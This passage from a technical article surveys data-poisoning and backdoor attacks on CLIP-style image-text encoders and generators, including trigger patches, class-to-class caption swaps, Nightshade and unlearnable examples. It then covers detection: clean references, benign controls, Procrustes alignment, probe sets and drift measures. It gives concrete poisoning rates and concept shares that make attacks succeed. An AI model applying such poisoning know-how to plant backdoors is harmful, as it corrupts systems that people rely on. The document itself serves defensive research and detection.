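To create the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put the same small checkerboard patch on many different photographs and paired them with captions about one target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs in three million, the embeddings of two images with the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, whatever else the images showed, compared with about 0.1 without the patch. The patch halves the distance between unrelated images, from about 1.34 to about 0.66, and gathers them into a new, tight cluster.

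Carlini and Terzis turned this comparison into the backdoor z-score. It is the average cosine between images with the trigger minus the average between images without it, divided by the standard deviation of the cosines between images without it. Their printed formula divides by the variance, but only the standard deviation fits their numbers. They place the cosine of 0.78 five standard deviations above normal, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, while the scores they report for successful backdoors are around 5.

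A backdoor can form a tight cluster and still fail to produce the label the attacker wanted. At the same poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack on zero-shot classifiers succeeded only 50% of the time. The score measures how close the triggered images are to each other, while the label depends on which class text they are closest to. Some backdoors also fooled zero-shot classification but not a linear probe, which never happened with single photographs. Carlini and Terzis don't explain this, but one possible reason is the modality gap. A cluster can be closest to the target's text without being among the target's images, which the probe uses to set its boundary.

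None of the poisoned or backdoored models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one. This is only indirect evidence that the other clusters stayed in place, because clusters can move a long way before classification fails. A better reason to expect little movement is that 300 photographs of varied subjects make up a tiny share of the training pairs for any common subject. The captions of the target class could move more if the class is rare, because 300 extra pairs may then be a large share of all the pairs that mention it.

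An experiment by Carlini and Terzis also supports the idea that the network learns a backdoor as a separate exception. They kept 300 poisoned pairs and varied the dataset between 50,000 and three million pairs, and the backdoor's strength hardly changed. Adding clean data did not dilute the poison because no clean pair contains the trigger, so every pair that contains it is poisoned, whatever the dataset's size. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor became weaker once the dataset exceeded a million pairs, so the trigger must still appear often enough in training for the network to learn it.

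The other experiment varied network size. A model with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor. Models with five million parameters acquired it only sometimes, scoring 5.4 in one case and 0.3 in another. At 30 million parameters, every score was between 5.1 and 5.9. A larger network has more capacity to learn exceptions. All of these networks are small by present standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect large encoders to be safer.

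Testing only ordinary images will not reveal the new cluster, and even a test with the right trigger can underestimate it. When the poisoned training images all had the patch in the same corner, the score fell if test images had it elsewhere. More recent attacks also produce such a cluster. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes triggered images that form a compact group while accuracy on clean images drops by less than 0.8%, although its attacker may also control the training.

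### One class paired with another

A class-to-class attack changes the relation between two existing clusters, and the result is visible without a trigger. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) paired captions about sheep with photographs of aeroplanes. (This is not the group of Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, who made the gradient argument described earlier.) They fine-tuned OpenAI's trained CLIP for ten passes over two captioned image collections combined, Flickr30k and half of PASCAL. They kept the other half of PASCAL, 500 photographs in 20 classes, for testing.

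The poison consisted of 125 pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.08%. To measure its effect, Yang and colleagues used each of the 125 test captions about sheep as a search query and ranked the test photographs by similarity. At least one aeroplane appeared in the first five results for 108 of these queries, a Hit@5 of 0.864. On average, about two photographs ranked above the highest-ranked aeroplane.

The published baseline Hit@5 is 0.088, but it used captions drawn at random from the test set, some of which presumably describe aeroplanes. A closer comparison is the original CLIP without fine-tuning, which scored 0.008, or a hit in one search out of 125. The attack therefore changed the results for sheep captions more than the published baseline suggests.

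General search quality stayed almost the same. Hit@10 for finding the right photograph from a caption was 0.968 in the poisoned model, compared with 0.971 in the clean one, and Hit@10 for finding the right caption from a photograph was 0.980, compared with 0.984.

#### The concept share

The poisoning rate was only 0.08%, but the dataset description in the appendix shows that the concept share was large. PASCAL has 50 photographs per class with five captions each, and half of them went into the training data. The training set therefore held 125 clean pairs with the label "sheep", as many as the poisoned ones, so 50% of the pairs that could be counted by label were poisoned. The true share was lower because Flickr30k, which has no labels, surely contains some sheep too, but Yang and colleagues don't count them. The same upper limit of 50% applies to the aeroplane photographs.

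If the share had been 50% on both sides, the one-way model from the previous section would predict a cosine of 0.32 between the image clusters of sheep and aeroplanes. It would also predict that sheep photographs remain the best match for sheep captions, with an ideal score twice that of aeroplanes. This fits the measured results, in which an aeroplane came first in only 28% of the searches, although one nearly always appeared in the first few places.

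Yang and colleagues also tried every combination of the 20 classes. Most attacks worked, but those that paired captions with photographs of people were noticeably weaker. Many photographs with other labels, such as "chair", also show people, so the dataset held far more clean pictures of people than were labeled as such, and the poisoned share was smaller.

The distortion also carried over to photographs and captions from a different dataset. When the researchers poisoned a model through Visual Genome and ran the searches on PASCAL, Hit@5 was 0.880, slightly higher than before. The encoder had learned a general association between sheep and aeroplanes, rather than just memorising particular pictures, as it does when the target is a single photograph.

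Hit rates depend on how many photographs are searched, so they are hard to compare between datasets. On COCO, with captions about boats and photographs of dogs, Hit@10 was 0.516, compared with 0.936 for sheep and aeroplanes. But the COCO test searched 3,900 photographs instead of 500. In both tests, the best-ranked target photograph was in the top 0.4% of the collection.

#### Which encoder moved

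Yang and colleagues measured drift as a cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine between an input's embeddings in the clean reference and in the poisoned encoder. Their results disagree about which encoder moves more:

| Fine-tuning data | Average text drift | Average image drift |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL, five runs | 0.103 | 0.094 |
| Flickr-PASCAL, one caption per image | 0.044 | 0.047 |
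| COCO, one caption per image | 0.047 | 0.064 |

Over the five runs, text embeddings moved significantly more than image embeddings (p = 0.0071), but the difference was small. The cosine distance was 0.103 for text, an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.094 for images, about 25 degrees. In the main text, however, Yang and colleagues conclude from an initial comparison that images move more, and results on the two datasets with one caption per image support this. These mixed results don't justify checking only one encoder.

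Average drift was also a poor measure of the attack's success. With one caption per image, drift on Flickr-PASCAL fell by more than half, but Hit@5 was still 0.848. The smaller dataset meant fewer training steps, which gave the two encoders less time to diverge. Much of the measured drift may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs, which would also occur between two clean encoders.

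Holding one encoder fixed during the poisoned fine-tuning is a better way to locate the damage. Yang and colleagues did this five times for each encoder. Hit@5 averaged 0.834 when only the image encoder could change, 0.754 when only the text encoder could, and 0.861 when both could. Either encoder alone can therefore produce most of the distortion. When the text encoder is frozen, text drift is exactly zero, so examining only the caption embeddings would miss the poisoning.

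An aeroplane came first in 25% of searches when only the text encoder could change, compared with 13% when only the image encoder could. But the highest-ranked aeroplane had a better average rank when only the image encoder could change. Changing the text encoder moves the sheep captions towards the aeroplanes and may leave the sheep photographs behind, while changing the image encoder moves the aeroplanes close to the sheep captions, where the sheep photographs already are. This would explain the figures, but the researchers did not test it.

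Another variant paired every poisoned sheep caption with the same aeroplane photograph. That photograph appeared among the first five results for 93% of the test captions about sheep. This attack puts a single image near a whole cluster of captions. Someone inspecting the image clusters would see one outlier, but a search engine would return that image for nearly every query about sheep.

### A whole concept and its neighbours

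When an encoder learns a false association for one concept, related concepts may shift with it. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known figures on this spread, but for text-to-image generators rather than contrastive encoders. Its attack makes a generator draw the wrong thing when a prompt names the poisoned concept, such as a cat instead of a dog. The researchers proposed it as a way for artists to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. They also released it as an app, which people downloaded 250,000 times in the first five days, so web data probably contains images altered in this way.

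#### How far the effect spread

Shan and colleagues poisoned individual concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, then prompted it for other concepts. They used a CLIP classifier to check whether each picture showed what its prompt named. The table shows the share of wrong pictures by the distance between the prompted concept and the poisoned one.

| Distance in text-embedding space | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned pairs | 200 poisoned pairs | 300 poisoned pairs |
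|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the poisoned concept) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Concepts in the last row were unaffected, since even clean generators were wrong in up to 8% of cases. The 18 nearest concepts, such as "puppy" and "husky" for "dog", were damaged almost as much as the poisoned concept. Tripling the number of poisoned pairs raised the share of wrong pictures from 22% to 55% for concepts at distances of 6 to 9, but made no difference at greater distances.

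These distances measure how close two concepts' names are in a text encoder. The experiment uses them to compare concepts and measures the damage in the generated pictures, so the table does not show that any embedding moved. Some of the distances exceed 2, the maximum between unit-length vectors, so they must come from embeddings that were not scaled to unit length and cannot be converted into the cosines used elsewhere. Shan and colleagues also examined one generator's attention maps, which link each word of a prompt to regions of the picture. After poisoning, the word "hat" was linked to a region shaped like a banana.

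Closeness in the text encoder doesn't fully predict which other concepts poisoning affects. After the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", a prompt for a painting by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan also produced wrong pictures. So did prompts for dragons, although "dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in the text encoder. Such concepts presumably share many training pictures. For a contrastive encoder, this suggests choosing the target neighbourhood by shared images as well as by similar names.

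#### The share of a concept's data

Nightshade also compares plain mismatched pairs with altered images. When Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on one million pairs, each of the 121 concepts they attacked had on average 2,260 clean pairs on related subjects. Adding 500 plain mismatched pairs per concept, a concept share of 18%, made 77% of the generated pictures wrong, and adding 1,000, a share of 31%, made 92% wrong. The altered images, which look like ordinary pictures of the right subject but resemble another concept in the generator's internal features, had a similar effect in much smaller numbers. On average, poisoned pairs equal to 2% of the clean related pairs were enough. The 2% should be read as a rough magnitude, because 2% of 2,260 is only 45 pairs, and elsewhere the paper gives success rates of 70–80% for 50 pairs. Still, the comparison shows that the effect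 of a given concept share depends heavily on what the poisoned pairs contain.

The widely quoted figure of about 100 poisoned images needs a similar reading. It comes largely from generators that had already been trained on hundreds of millions of images, and that the researchers then updated with 100,000 new clean pairs plus the poison. The earlier data held about 986,000 pairs related to each concept. In the same proportion, the 100,000 new pairs would contain only about 160, so a hundred poisoned pairs would make up more than a third of the update's data on that concept. The poison's effect apparently depended on its share of the latest round of training, which matters for encoders too, since many users fine-tune a published CLIP model on a small dataset of their own.

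Training from scratch on a web-scale set would require far more poison. In LAION-Aesthetic, about 620,000 of the 600 million pairs (0.104%) involve "dragon" or related terms. If the 2% figure held at that scale, which nobody has established, poisoning "dragon" would take more than 12,000 poisoned pairs.

#### When many concepts are poisoned

Attacks on separate concepts can coexist in one generator, but a large number of them degrades its output overall. Shan and colleagues measured how well pictures match their prompts (higher is better) and how far they are statistically from real pictures (lower is better). A clean generator scored 0.33 and 15.0. With 250 poisoned concepts the scores were 0.24 and 39.6, and with 500 they were 0.21 and 47.4, close to the 0.20 and 49.4 of random noise. Even prompts for unattacked concepts, such as "seashell", gave unusable pictures.

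Each concept received 100 poisoned pairs, so 250 concepts meant 25,000 poisoned pairs alongside 100,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 20%. At 500 concepts, the rate was 33%. The experiment shows that many local attacks can add up to availability poisoning, but at rates that would be hard to reach in a web-scale dataset.

#### Does this apply to contrastive encoders?

Plain mismatched pairs harm both generators and contrastive encoders. Nightshade's altered images are different because the alterations target a generator's features. Shan and colleagues conclude that they have little effect on the features of models that match images with text, including CLIP. Captioning tests support this, since captioning programs given an altered picture of a dog often still described a dog or something related. If an encoder still represents the picture as a dog and the caption says "dog", there is no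 mismatch for it to learn from. Training a contrastive encoder on Nightshade images should therefore distort it much less than training a generator on them. This is an inference from filtering and captioning tests, not from a comparison of encoders trained with and without such images.

The attack's developers also tested how long the effect lasts. They poisoned a generator with 500 pairs and then trained it on 200,000 clean pairs, but 84% of its pictures for the poisoned concept were still wrong. Any one concept is rare in such a sample, so only a few hundred of the clean pairs would have shown the poisoned concept correctly.

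### A whole dataset

Availability poisoning is also called indiscriminate poisoning. When data owners use it to protect their data, researchers call the poisoned samples unlearnable examples. Most experiments assume that the attacker can alter all or nearly all of the training set, which is unrealistic for a web-scale collection but possible for someone who publishes their own dataset, such as a hospital that shares scans.

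*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) gives the clearest evidence of what happens to the embeddings, though for encoders trained on images alone. These encoders learn to give similar embeddings to two copies of the same image with different random crops and colours. The poison is faint noise, added to every image, that lets the encoder match the copies without recognising what they show. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced the accuracy of a linear probe from 91.8% to 44.9%. Random noise of the same maximum strength reduced accuracy only to 90.4%, so the damage came from the design of the noise rather than from worse image quality.

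He et al. measured the structure of the embedding space as well as accuracy. In an encoder trained on a milder version of the poison, the cosine distance between two copies of a poisoned image that differed in crop or colour was always close to zero. For clean images, the distance could be as large as one, meaning the two embeddings were perpendicular. The encoder had learned to group images by their noise, and without the noise it couldn't match altered copies of the same picture.

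Clusters of clean images become wide and blurred under these conditions. The researchers also tracked how evenly the embeddings spread over the space, but they identified the matching of copies as the part of training that failed. An examiner should therefore expect a loss of grouping, not necessarily a dimensional collapse. Some grouping survived even the strongest attack, since accuracy was still 44.9%, far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

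The damage extended to datasets whose images the researchers had not altered. The same encoder's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 16.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.2% to 43.1% on STL-10. A class-to-class attack would have left most of the classes in these datasets unaffected.

How much of the dataset the attacker controls makes an enormous difference. He and colleagues varied this share, and also trained encoders on the clean images alone:

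| Share of images poisoned | Probe accuracy with the poisoned images | Probe accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

At poisoning rates of 20% and below, the poisoned images did no more harm than leaving them out would have. The remaining gap to 91.8% isn't evidence of damage, because an encoder trained on 95% of the images, all clean, also reached only 89.5%. By contrast, poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough for the backdoor in a CLIP-style model. Papers don't all calculate the share of poisoned data the same way. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) divides the amount of poison by the amount of clean data, so its value of 0.25 corresponds to a poisoning rate of 20%.

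#### Image-text data

There is less evidence for contrastive image-text encoders. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied existing image-noise methods to captioned images and found that they gave only limited protection. In ordinary classification, thousands of images share a label, so a model can learn to associate one kind of noise with that label. In captioned data, nearly every image has its own caption, and the caption embeddings are scattered across the space, so there is no common point for the model to associate with the noise.

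Liu and colleagues obtained a stronger effect by altering captions as well as images, which gives the encoder a link to learn between the two alterations. They report that encoders trained on such data perform retrieval at nearly half the level of random guessing. They explain that the altered images and captions gather in similar regions, and the encoder learns to match those instead of the content. The retrieval score is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because the score would also be low if the concepts had merged, or if the images had kept their clusters and lost only their connection to the right captions. The clusters within each modality would look very different in these cases.

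The experiments used small datasets because training on a large one is expensive, so they don't show what would happen at web scale. Research on protecting captioned data now extends to the fine-tuning of large vision-language models, the subject of *To See is Not to Learn* (2026).

### Random caption noise as a comparison

To recognise poisoning, an examiner needs to know how ordinary errors in web captions affect the clusters. The matrix from the previous section shows the effect in the simplest case.

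Suppose again that there are 1,000 equally common concepts, and that a fraction $e$ of each concept's captions come from the other 999 at random. The largest singular value is still 1. All the others, which measure how well the data distinguish the concepts, are equal to

$$1 - e - \frac{e}{999}.$$

When random noise makes 10% of captions wrong, every distinction between concepts keeps 90% of its strength. If two concepts swap 10% of their captions instead, the distinction between them falls to 80% of its strength and all the others are unchanged. Random noise would have to affect 20% of all captions in the dataset to weaken that distinction as much, while the swap affects only 0.02%.

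Even at 20%, random noise would leave the image clusters almost perpendicular, because it weakens all the distinctions equally and brings no concept closer to one particular other. CLIP's own loss gives the same contrast. For random noise at 10%, the ideal gap between the scores of a right and a wrong caption is

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1/999} \approx 9.1,$$

while for the swap it is 2.2. At a temperature of 0.01, these gaps correspond to differences in cosine of 0.091 and 0.022.

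The encoders in Nakada and colleagues' digit-and-clothing experiment failed more abruptly than this equal weakening can explain. With limited data, random errors don't cancel out exactly, and accidental patterns among them can become stronger than the true distinctions once those distinctions are weak enough.

Natural errors are also unevenly spread, and they bring similar concepts such as dogs and wolves closer together. Sheep and aeroplanes are not similar, so if their clusters move closer together, deliberate poisoning is more likely. An attack on two similar concepts would be much harder to distinguish from noise this way. In that case, it helps to train a second encoder for comparison, on data with the same number of wrong captions assigned at random. If two clusters are closer in the suspect encoder than in the comparison encoder, the cause is something other than the number of errors.

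## Comparing a suspect encoder with a clean one

Two clusters that lie close together in a suspect encoder may have been close before any poisoning. To find out, an examiner needs a clean reference, a second encoder that shows where the clusters would have been without the poisoned pairs. Most of the work is making sure that any difference between the two encoders comes from those pairs and not from ordinary training.

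### Choosing the clean reference

The ideal clean encoder has the same architecture and starting weights as the suspect one and is trained the same way, but without the poisoned pairs. Researchers who add the poison themselves can train such an encoder, replacing the poisoned pairs with clean ones so that both encoders train for the same number of steps.

Someone who receives a finished encoder rarely knows which training pairs were poisoned, so they usually cannot train a clean version for comparison. If the encoder's maker fine-tuned a published model, that model is the usual substitute, but the drift between the two then includes everything that fine-tuning changed. The published model may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages, in which case both encoders have the same distortion and the comparison does not reveal it.

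If the clean model started from the same weights as the suspect one, swapping their encoders can also help locate the damage. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, did this with a reproduction of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The fully clean model gave triggered images the attacker's label 10% of the time. Pairing the suspect image encoder with the clean text encoder raised this to 99.99%, while the reverse pairing left it at 10%, so the backdoor was in the image encoder. The swap can mislead if both encoders have shifted together, because each then fits only its own partner, so poor general accuracy in a mixed pair is not evidence of poisoning.

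#### If there is no such reference

An examiner can still use a trusted encoder from elsewhere, with different training data and perhaps a different architecture. Its coordinates are unrelated to the suspect's, so the examiner compares each input's nearest neighbours instead. For example, if six of the ten images nearest to a sheep photograph are the same in both encoders, the two lists contain 14 different images between them, and the agreement is 6/14, or 0.43. This ratio is called the k-nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) includes it among the measures that work for embeddings of different dimensions. A concept whose lists agree much less than those of comparable concepts is worth investigating, although differences in training data can also change an image's neighbours.

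Another such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities in one encoder with all those in the other. Put the embeddings of the same inputs in the columns of two matrices, $C$ for the trusted encoder and $S$ for the suspect, and subtract each encoder's mean. The linear version, as *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) defines it, is one minus

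$$\frac{\lVert CS^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert CC^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert SS^\top\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The fraction is 1 if one set of embeddings is a rotated copy of the other. Since CKA gives one figure for the whole collection, it is a poor way to find damage to a single concept.

Without a trusted encoder, the suspect can only be examined by itself, and most methods for doing this look for backdoors. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) points out that detectors built for ordinary classifiers hardly work on encoders because they require class labels. According to *BackdoorIDS* (2026), some newer methods need only auxiliary data, but one performs poorly on convolutional encoders and another depends on how closely that data resembles the encoder's training data. Such methods may reveal a trigger, but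 they cannot show that the embeddings of sheep have moved towards those of aeroplanes, because that requires knowing where the sheep embeddings were before.

### The benign control

Any further training moves embeddings, so the examiner also needs a benign control, an encoder that starts from the same weights as the suspect and is trained for the same number of steps, but only on clean data. Its drift from the reference shows how far embeddings move without poisoning.

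Embeddings can move a lot during training even without poisoning. Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information*, trained a CLIP model on COCO and then on five successive parts of Flickr30k, all without poisoned data. By the end, the embeddings of 99.8% of the COCO test images had turned more than 30 degrees from their original directions. This corresponds to a cosine distance above 0.13, while the average distances in Yang and colleagues' poisoned encoders were at most about 0.10. The two experiments used different models and training, so the figures can't be used to judge which change was worse, but they do show that a drift of 0.10 can't be interpreted without a control.

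Training on clean data can also reduce retrieval accuracy. In the same experiment, the share of COCO images for which the right caption ranked first fell from 14.7% to 6.1% after clean training. Without a control, an examiner could easily have mistaken this drop for an effect of poisoning.

Comparing the suspect encoder with one clean encoder isn't enough, because clean training runs also differ from each other. Each run uses a random data order and, when training from scratch, random starting weights. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the language model BERT 25 times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the data order and starting weights. They stress that results from a single trained model may not hold for the training procedure in general.

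The number of runs needed depends on the claim. To judge one downloaded encoder, an examiner needs several benign controls but no second copy of the suspect. If the suspect were just another clean run of the same kind, its target concept would drift further than in all $n$ controls with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.17 for five controls and 0.05 for 19. If drift varies normally between runs, five controls can be enough, provided the suspect's drift is about three standard deviations from their mean. A claim that a type of poison damages encoders in general also requires repeating the poisoned training, preferably with the same seeds as the clean runs.

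### Direct comparison or a fitted rotation

The contrastive loss depends only on the cosines between embeddings within one model. Rotating all the image and text embeddings together leaves those cosines unchanged, along with every classification and search result. Two encoders can therefore group concepts identically but give them different coordinates. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's CLIP models with three independently trained ones. Embeddings of the same pet photograph in two models had a cosine near 0. After a single fitted rotation, the cosine was about 0.8 to 0.9.

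Embeddings from the two encoders can be compared directly if both encoders started from the same trained weights and training was too short to rotate the whole space. The same starting weights alone are not enough. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, which met that condition, nearly every image's embedding turned by more than 30 degrees, but about 74% of the angles between pairs of images changed by less than 10 degrees. Much of the movement was therefore common to all images and would have appeared as drift in a direct comparison. It is safest to always fit a rotation and report the drift with and without it.

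#### Orthogonal Procrustes

The standard way to find the rotation is orthogonal Procrustes. The examiner picks a set of anchors, which are inputs unrelated to the suspected target. Their clean embeddings form the columns of $C$, and their suspect embeddings form the columns of $S$ in the same order. The method finds the matrix $Q$ that minimises

$$\lVert QS - C\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^\top Q = I.$$

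This is the sum of the squared distances between matching columns. The condition allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. The solution comes from one singular value decomposition:

$$CS^\top = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad Q = UV^\top.$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives a short proof. When the square is expanded, $Q$ affects only the sum of the dot products of matching columns, and $Q = UV^\top$ maximises this sum. For embeddings of length one, the method therefore maximises the average cosine between each anchor's clean and suspect embeddings.

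In a two-dimensional example, a suspect encoder has rotated the whole space by 90 degrees, and poisoning has also moved the embeddings of dogs onto those of lorries. Drift in this table is one minus the cosine.

| Concept | Clean | Suspect | Drift before fitting | Suspect after fitting | Drift after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lorries (anchor) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| bridges (anchor) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
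| sheep | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| dogs | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.2 | (1, 0) | 0.4 |

Before fitting, the three undamaged concepts have a drift of 1.0, and the only damaged one has the smallest drift of all. With lorries and bridges as anchors,

$$CS^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is already a rotation, so $Q$ is the same matrix. Applying it rotates all the embeddings back by 90 degrees, leaving only the drift of the dog embeddings.

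The anchors must not include the target. If dogs were a third anchor, the best rotation would be 73 degrees instead of 90. The dogs' measured drift would fall from 0.40 to 0.19, and the undamaged concepts would each show a false drift of 0.04.

#### Practical limits of the fit

A fit needs more anchors than the embeddings have dimensions. With 512-dimensional embeddings, a few hundred anchors leave part of the rotation undetermined. The anchors don't have to cover many subjects, since Gupta and colleagues found that images from 10 to 15 classes of pets were usually enough to align the other classes too. The examiner should not reuse the anchors as the unrelated concepts whose drift is measured later, because the fit minimizes the anchors' drift and this would exaggerate the contrast with the target.

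The same rotation should be used to align both image and text embeddings. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a rotation fitted on images also aligned the texts. Fitting a separate rotation for texts could hide damage, because rotating texts relative to images changes the cosines between them. Ni and colleagues attribute the drop in retrieval performance to such a mismatch, because text embeddings mostly rotated by 20 to 30 degrees and image embeddings by more than 30. These angles alone don't prove a mismatch, since a single rotation can turn vectors in different regions by different amounts. But a shared rotation preserves the cosines between images and texts, so something else must also have changed to lower retrieval performance.

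Gupta and colleagues also subtract each encoder's mean embedding before fitting, separately for images and texts, and then add the mean of the encoder they are aligning to. This brings matching embeddings closer but removes any overall shift of texts relative to images. An examiner who does the same should report the modality gap separately.

When Gupta and colleagues allowed more flexible maps, either any linear map or a small neural network, the images matched more closely but the relations between images and texts became distorted. A map that can stretch the space could also undo the damage being investigated.

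*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal dimensions as a requirement of Procrustes alignment. Gupta and colleagues avoided this requirement by using a rectangular matrix $Q$, which let them align a 512-dimensional CLIP model with a 768-dimensional one.

Even the best fit between two encoders may be poor. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, prove that if the root-mean-square difference between two models' dot products is $\delta$, the mean squared distance after the best fit is at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$ in $D$ dimensions. For $D = 512$ this is $32\delta$, so a $\delta$ of 0.01 guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.84. A $\delta$ of 0.1 guarantees nothing, because the bound of 3.2 exceeds 2, the largest value possible after a best fit. The drift that remains in held-out unrelated inputs is a better guide to the quality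 of the fit than this bound.

The size of the rotation is also worth reporting. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of how Sinhala words changed meaning over the centuries, measures it as $\lVert Q - I\rVert_F$, which is 0 for no rotation and about 32 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. A large rotation is harmless only if every stored embedding comes from the same encoder. A search engine that compares queries from the new encoder with an index built by the old one would fail, even though no concept has moved relative to another.

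### Probe sets

Damage limited to one concept is hard to detect with a general test set. Suppose that 100 of the set's 10,000 prompts concern the poisoned concept, and that the mean similarity between these prompts and their images falls from 0.30 to 0.20. If the other prompts are unaffected, the mean over the whole set falls by only 0.001. Differences between clean training runs can easily be larger than that.

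The examiner needs separate sets of probes, the inputs on which to measure drift, for the target, its neighbourhood and matched unrelated concepts. If the examiner suspects that captions about sheep now match photographs of aeroplanes, the target set contains phrases about sheep, and the unrelated set might contain bicycles and chairs. The neighbourhood contains lambs and goats, and should also include concepts that often share pictures with sheep, such as sheepdogs. Photographs of aeroplanes need their own sets, with helicopters and gliders as neighbours, because training may have changed either the text encoder or the image encoder.

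Unrelated concepts should match the target in everything except the suspected poisoning. They should be about as common in the training data and equally specific, and the prompts should use the same wording. Chen and Zhu (2026) introduced the drift measures below for backdoored encoders in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*. They combined 20 subjects with six descriptions to get 120 prompts per set. To test a style such as black-and-white photography, they kept the subjects and replaced the descriptions with neutral ones.

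The examiner must choose the probes before seeing any drift. An examiner who picks the concepts that moved most and calls them the target would find a target in any encoder. If no target is suspected, a scan of many concepts can identify candidates, but a scan of 1,000 clean concepts at the 5% significance level will flag about 50 by chance. Each candidate then needs a new test with fresh probes and, ideally, new controls.

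### Three measures of drift

#### Drift score

With $f_c(x)$ for the embedding of input $x$ in the clean reference and $f_s(x)$ for its aligned embedding in the suspect encoder, the drift score is the cosine distance that Yang and colleagues also used:

$$1 - \cos\big(f_c(x), f_s(x)\big).$$

Cosine distance runs from 0 to 2, but it isn't proportional to the angle. An angle of 10 degrees gives a distance of 0.015, and an angle of 20 degrees gives 0.060, four times as much.

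Whether a score is large depends on the encoder's baseline similarity. An image whose embedding moved to that of an unrelated image would typically score 0.53 in OpenAI's CLIP but 0.9 in Carlini and Terzis's model.

The drift score measures how far an embedding moved, but not in which direction. Sheep could score 0.1 by moving either towards aeroplanes or away from them. The score also doesn't measure whether the members of a group moved together, which the other two measures do. Cluster scores measure whether two groups now overlap.

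#### Local sensitivity

Local sensitivity measures how much the drift changes between neighbouring inputs. Write $\Delta(x) = f_s(x) - f_c(x)$ for the drift vector. For an input $x_0$ with neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_M$, local sensitivity is the average of

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta(x_i) - \Delta(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_c(x_i) - f_c(x_0)\rVert}$$

over the neighbours. Chen and Zhu add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

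Suppose "a sheep in a field" and "a lamb in a field" are 0.5 apart in the clean encoder and their drift vectors differ by 0.2. The ratio of drift difference to distance is 0.4. If "a goat in a field" is 0.4 from the sheep prompt and their drift vectors differ by 0.3, the ratio for that pair is 0.75. The local sensitivity at the sheep prompt is the mean of the two ratios, 0.575.

Local sensitivity is zero when a whole neighbourhood shifts by the same vector, however far it moves. The measure also can't distinguish merging from spreading, because the ratio is exactly 1 both when two inputs end up at the same point and when the distance between them doubles in the same direction. Noise alone can produce high values for very close neighbours. At a clean distance of 0.05, a random difference of 0.03 gives a ratio of 0.6. Without alignment, even the harmless 90-degree turn in the example would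 give every pair a ratio of 1.41.

#### Directional concentration

Directional concentration shows whether the drift varies along a few directions or many. The differences $\Delta(x_i) - \Delta(x_0)$ form the rows of a matrix with singular values $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$, and the measure is the share of the squared singular values that belongs to the $k$ largest:

$$\frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_k^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

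If the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 12. The concentration is 9/12 = 0.75 for $k = 1$ and 10/12 = 0.83 for $k = 2$.

Singular values of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 also give 0.75, so the concentration can be high even when the embeddings barely move. It also depends on the number of neighbours. Five neighbours yield at most five singular values, so the concentration for $k = 2$ is at least 0.4, even if the singular values are all equal. Concentrations are therefore comparable only when they use the same number of neighbours and the same $k$. A high concentration does not imply dimensional collapse, because it is computed from the changes in the embeddings, not from the embeddings themselves.

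### Comparing the groups

The benign control allows a simple correction. Suppose the average drift scores are as follows (invented for the example):

| | Target | Neighbourhood | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect encoder | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Benign control | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

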